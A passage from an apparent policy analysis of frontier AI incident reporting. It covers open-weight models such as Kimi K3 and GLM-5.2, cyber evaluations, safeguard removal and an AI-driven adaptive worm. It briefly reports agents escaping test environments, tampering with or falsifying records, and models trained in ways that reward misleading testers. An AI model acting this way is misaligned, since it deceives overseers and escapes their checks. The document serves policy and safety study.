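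| Response | What prompted it | Did it need legal power? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials urged banks to test their systems, April | Anthropic's announcement | No, though bank regulators have power over banks |
| Maintainers fixed open-source flaws, from spring | Anthropic's private reports | No |
| Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, June | A disputed weakness in the safeguards | Yes, over exports |
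| OpenAI asked for a stricter law, August | The attack and the publicity about it | No, but changing the law does |
| Operators updated PHP or went offline, October | Private reports, then public alerts | Only for US federal agencies |
| California sued OpenAI, November | The attack, OpenAI's disclosures and the state's investigation | Yes, under general state law |

None of these responses is known to have begun with a report required by a frontier AI law. Warnings without legal power worked best where the people who received them could fix the problem themselves. Changing a developer's behaviour against its wishes required legal power, or at least the fear of it.

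### What aviation reporting can and can't teach

Aviation has the best-known reporting system run by an agency that can't punish anyone. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

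The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to their regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of near misses and hazards. NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport with confusing lights.

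Unlike NASA, the FAA can order people to act, and it also gives them a reason to report. Someone who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still act on facts it learns elsewhere. So the system works alongside a strong regulator, and its main incentive depends on that regulator's power to punish.

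Several other features of aviation may not carry over to AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report would probably identify its source. Pilots report their own mistakes to protect their licences, whereas a company also has to consider investors, customers and lawsuits. Publishing an aviation hazard rarely helps anyone cause a crash, but publishing a way to make an AI agent escape its test environment could help an attacker. Airport lights usually stay in place long enough for someone to fix a reported problem, while developers may replace a model within months.

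The TWA crash supports one part of the case for AI reporting. If OpenAI had reported the message boards that its agents used in May, a neutral office could have told other developers about them.

### A joint centre, or a duty to act

Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would be such an office for national security threats. It would receive companies' reports and give companies classified information about what hostile groups are trying to build, to help the companies design better safeguards. The government and companies would share governance of the centre. It would begin with biological threats, test models with classified data and rehearse crises so that officials wouldn't have to improvise as they did in June.

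Hersman wants clear barriers against using the shared information for punitive regulation or law enforcement, so that companies will trust the centre. The centre could therefore learn that a developer had ignored its own alarms and be unable to tell a prosecutor. After reporting, a company would have no obligation under the arrangement to delay a release or repair a safeguard. Legislators might also decide that the problem was under control and drop stricter rules. Critics already have reason to suspect this. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, pointed out in August that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

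That reply is strongest against a centre that replaces regulation, but Hersman proposes one that would add to other efforts. An ordinary regulator without security clearance also couldn't handle the intelligence involved. As a compromise, legislators could protect companies' reports in the way the AI Incident Reporting Act would, but exclude crimes and serious accidents from that protection, as the aviation rules do.

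Leicht has a different worry, which is that if this work moves into classified channels, outsiders could no longer check the government's judgments and intelligence agencies could gain lasting control over who may use advanced AI. Leicht would rather have independent evaluators, and investigators who can demand evidence but not regulate, like the US board that investigates transport accidents.

Legislators could also require the centre to alert the agency responsible for a threatened sector within a fixed time, and require that agency to record what it did. Congress could then find out whether a warning never reached the agency or the agency did not act on it, although neither requirement would give officials power over a developer.

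## What stays useful once an open model has caught up

Defenders often need longer to prepare than open-weight models need to catch up. For example, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May 2026 still had no known fix in November. The argument for reporting duties therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that developers' disclosures stay useful after anyone can download an equivalent model.

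A company's disclosures about its own service, such as which accounts it banned, matter less once attackers can do without that service. Its disclosures about the systems attackers want to break into, such as an unfixed browser flaw, still matter whichever model the attackers use. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| What a closed developer discloses | What is left when an open-weight model matches it | How well it lasts |
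|---|---|---|
| That a dangerous capability exists | Little, because anyone can try the open-weight model | Poorly |
| How someone measured it | A test that also works on open-weight models | Well, until models score near the maximum |
| Which harms it enables | A list of what to test and protect first | Fairly well |
| Which defences work | Protection against attackers using any model | Best |
| Which safeguards failed | Lessons about refusals, but not about bans or monitoring | Partly |
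| Who misuses it, and how | Motives and methods, but not accounts | Partly |

### Reusing tests on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Outsiders therefore had up to eleven days to test it before anyone could download it. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used that time to test the model and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

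One of their two tests was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's earlier comparison of seven models on it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

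The older results made the new one easy to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 did about as well on this test as a closed model released five months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. AISI had reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, and its advice to install updates and keep thorough logs applies equally to Kimi K3.

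The second test, ExploitBench, records how many of 16 milestones a model reaches on each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The last milestone is running the attacker's own code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview reached it on 18 flaws. Among eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on a single flaw. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, but it reached 32% of all the milestones, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

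GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest closed models, but open-weight models still have plenty of room to improve on it. Lee and Brumley also published their code and fixed the version of every component, which should let evaluators run the same test years from now.

Results from closed models can also make it cheaper to assess an open one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method. CAISI estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is

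*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 91%. Once evaluators know how difficult the tasks are from earlier models' results, they can run a new model on some of the tasks and estimate how it would do on the rest. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4-Pro on a set of hard security challenges.

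The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. It also gives wide margins of error when evaluators have few results, as with Kimi K3, whose overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. Scores from different assessments aren't interchangeable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24% in the joint one.

Evaluators did reuse tests first run on closed models, but this gives only limited support for reporting duties because the two tests came from a government institute and a university, not from a developer's legally required report. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did use two OpenAI tests, but they measure programming and scientific reasoning. OpenAI has kept private the 15 attack scenarios that helped it rate GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so nobody outside the company can run them on Kimi K3. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their results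 but lets them keep the tests private. Requiring developers to share tests confidentially with government evaluators would preserve more of the tests' value and keep the questions out of other models' training data.

Officials also have to keep publishing closed-model results. The Trump administration stopped releasing CAISI's assessments in June, yet these two, both of Chinese models, came out in July. They included closed models for comparison, without which a hospital's security team would learn very little from a score of 32%.

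### Similar general ability, different hazards

An announcement that a closed model has a dangerous capability works as a forecast that open-weight models may gain it too. According to Figueiredo, AISI has used Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 this way, warning that open models could soon gain similar cyber skills. The forecast loses its value once open models have the capability.

It is also a loose forecast, because models with similar general ability can pose different hazards. Kimi K3 seemed close to the best closed models in general but was far behind them at hacking. GLM-5.2 was more advanced at hacking than it was overall. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a model released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of one released in February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro may have resembled GLM-5.2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months,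 according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier overall. AISI put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. So an official who knows only that an open-weight model has "caught up" can't tell which hazards it brings.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for Kimi K3's profile. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hazards to open ones. But the accusation is unproven, and Anthropic's own research on such copying is evidence against this explanation.

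Closed developers' reports are harder to replace for biological weapons. The institutes tested Kimi K3 only on hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Biosecurity officials who want to know what an open-weight model of this strength might contribute to such weapons still have to rely heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic reported about their own models.

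### Defences last longer than safeguards

Unlike a safeguard, which restricts the model, a defence protects the potential victim. In one AISI project, a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a cloud system to reach other users' data, for less than £150. The attack needed five independent steps, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Blocking any one of those steps stops that attack, whether the attacker uses a closed or an open-weight model.

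Monitoring and account bans don't apply to downloaded models, and refusals are weak protection. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop its attempts either.

Results from testing a model without its safeguards stay useful once an open model has caught up. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of Astra that lacked the usual refusals. That version's scores are a better guide to a future open-weight equivalent than the public version's scores, because a malicious user would remove the open model's refusals.

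Information about which safeguards survive further training also stays useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable options, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Filtering isn't enough by itself, because a user can still give the model the missing information. Methods that make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have done worse, and researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A closed developer that reports what its filtering achieved also helps open-weight developers.

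Information about malicious users goes out of date sooner, because they can leave hosted services. For now, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models learn from abuse of comparable hosted models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and available time, so that developers test their models against realistic ones. Misuse reports could supply those descriptions.

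### When open developers publish little

Z.ai's account of GLM-5.2 omitted the model's dangers, reporting no results of its own on hacking, agent security or safeguards. It also exaggerated the model's strengths. Z.ai published programming results and claimed that the model's ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

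Some Western companies also leave gaps in their safety reporting. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type, but no tests of dangerous capabilities. One developer could therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

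A report on a closed model becomes more useful when the developer of a similar open-weight model discloses nothing, but it can also mislead. Someone with the weights can train the open model on new material and give it a skill that no closed developer has tested for. Official evaluators haven't measured this well. CAISI didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to bring out the full abilities of the models it tested, so their results are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

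In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested the worst case by examining how they might perform after tampering. According to Zhang, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI needed the closed model's score to judge how much risk the release would add.

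### A hazard that began with a small open model

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself between machines. Older worms carry a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so defenders can stop them by fixing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate way into each machine. It ran the model on computers it had already taken over, so it did not rely on any company's service. In a sealed laboratory network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, it copied itself to an average of about 20 in a week.

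The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, and earlier evaluators had judged models of that size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that the evaluators underestimated these models, because suitable software around a model can supply much of the knowledge it lacks. The paper hadn't completed peer review, and the researchers had put the weaknesses in the network themselves. They had also left out features that would help the worm hide, which a real attacker might add.

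This is the strongest counterexample to the premise that closed frontier developers meet new hazards first. A closed developer could report that its model was good at hacking, or that it could copy itself. But the new danger was that no company could switch the attack off, which requires weights an attacker can run. The frontier AI laws would probably not have covered it either, because they apply to much larger models.

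Knowledge of defences stayed useful, though some of it lost value. Guan and colleagues expect familiar measures, such as isolating parts of a network, to slow a worm of this kind. Fixing one flaw would not stop it, because it could look for another way in. The worm also exploited flaws that were made public only after its model was trained, so organisations may have less time to install a fix once a flaw is announced.

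Officials learned about the worm without a reporting law. The researchers told several Canadian government bodies before publication, withheld technical details and are setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. The University of Toronto warned that cyber defences were not yet ready. No company had to find or report the hazard, but the warning depended on a university team choosing to look for it.

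### Incident reporting beyond frontier developers

Matias and Zhang (2026) consider the Toronto result more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, they call New York's RAISE Act an important step but argue that it can't deal with open models or AI agents. The law selects developers by the money and computing power behind their models. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

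They also want reports from everyone involved in putting a model to use, because the original developer of an open-weight model can't observe incidents. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent, built on downloaded weights, sends patients' records to the wrong people. The hospital, the company that built the agent or the company that hosts it might notice. Under the RAISE Act, none of them would normally have to report this as an AI incident, because none is a frontier developer. The original developer might never hear about it. Even if it did, it could publish a corrected model but couldn't make anyone install it.

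Reports from hospitals, software companies and hosting companies would reveal accidents better than deliberate misuse, since criminals won't report their own attacks. Victims might, and California's portal already accepts reports from the public. The main practical difficulty is that a reporting duty triggered by an AI system's independence and access to tools could cover a great many small organisations. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. The duty would therefore need a threshold for how serious an incident must be.

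Matias and Zhang want common standards for reports and the investigations that follow, and systems that make reporting cheaper. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want investigators to document conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. A hospital with no AI specialists would have trouble noticing that an agent had falsified its records.

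### A framework from an open-weight developer

The framework by Tse and colleagues is partly an attempt by an open-weight developer to regulate itself. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and they published it in November 2026, five months after GLM-5.2 came out without safety results. It judges a release on four things:

- the settings in which people will use the model
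- the people who might cause harm with it
- what the model can do, including after malicious training
- how well society can withstand the harm

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't restrict who uses it. Under their scheme, developers may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, must limit or stage the release in the yellow zone, and must suspend it in the red zone.

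The framework from Tse and colleagues would vary the scrutiny of an open-weight model based on how it compares with the closed frontier. A model well behind the frontier would need only simple evaluation, while one ahead of it would need the most intensive testing, an independent audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Without honest reports on closed models, an open-weight developer would struggle to know which level of scrutiny applied.

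Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This provided a period of early warning that the GLM-5.2 release had lacked. The framework is voluntary, though, and Z.ai decides for itself when a model is safe enough. It also covers only models near the frontier, so it wouldn't have applied to the small model behind the Toronto worm.

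### If an open developer took the lead

Suppose the next Kimi model mastered a new kind of cyberattack before any other model, open or closed. Closed developers' reports could not provide early warning of it, so the first warning would have to come from the open developer or from people testing its hosted version. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the planned release of the weights. If defenders had started preparing then and needed 180 days, as in the earlier illustration, the open-weight model would have been available for 176 days before they finished. A staged release could shorten that exposure, but a company with the best model would face great commercial pressure not to delay.

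California would struggle to enforce its reporting requirements against an open-weight developer with no American assets. The European Union would have more leverage if the developer wanted European customers.

Governments could also test every important model themselves. A proposal in Just Security calls for American testing standards that would apply equally to open and closed models, foreign and domestic. According to the proposal, no Chinese model would come close to passing. That looks too sweeping, at least for resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent, because none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. NIST could issue such standards but couldn't make them binding.

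Reporting duties on closed developers would still provide some useful information. Closed developers could be the first to meet some hazards, because an open developer might lead in general ability but trail in hacking or biology, as Kimi K3 trailed in hacking. Closed developers' incident reports would show how agents escape from tests or tamper with records, which could help operators of open-weight agents. Their test results would help evaluators work out how much risk a new open-weight model added. But these duties could not give advance notice of what the leading open-weight model could do, or reveal how people used it after downloading it. For that model, officials would depend on what its developer chose to share and on how quickly they could test it.
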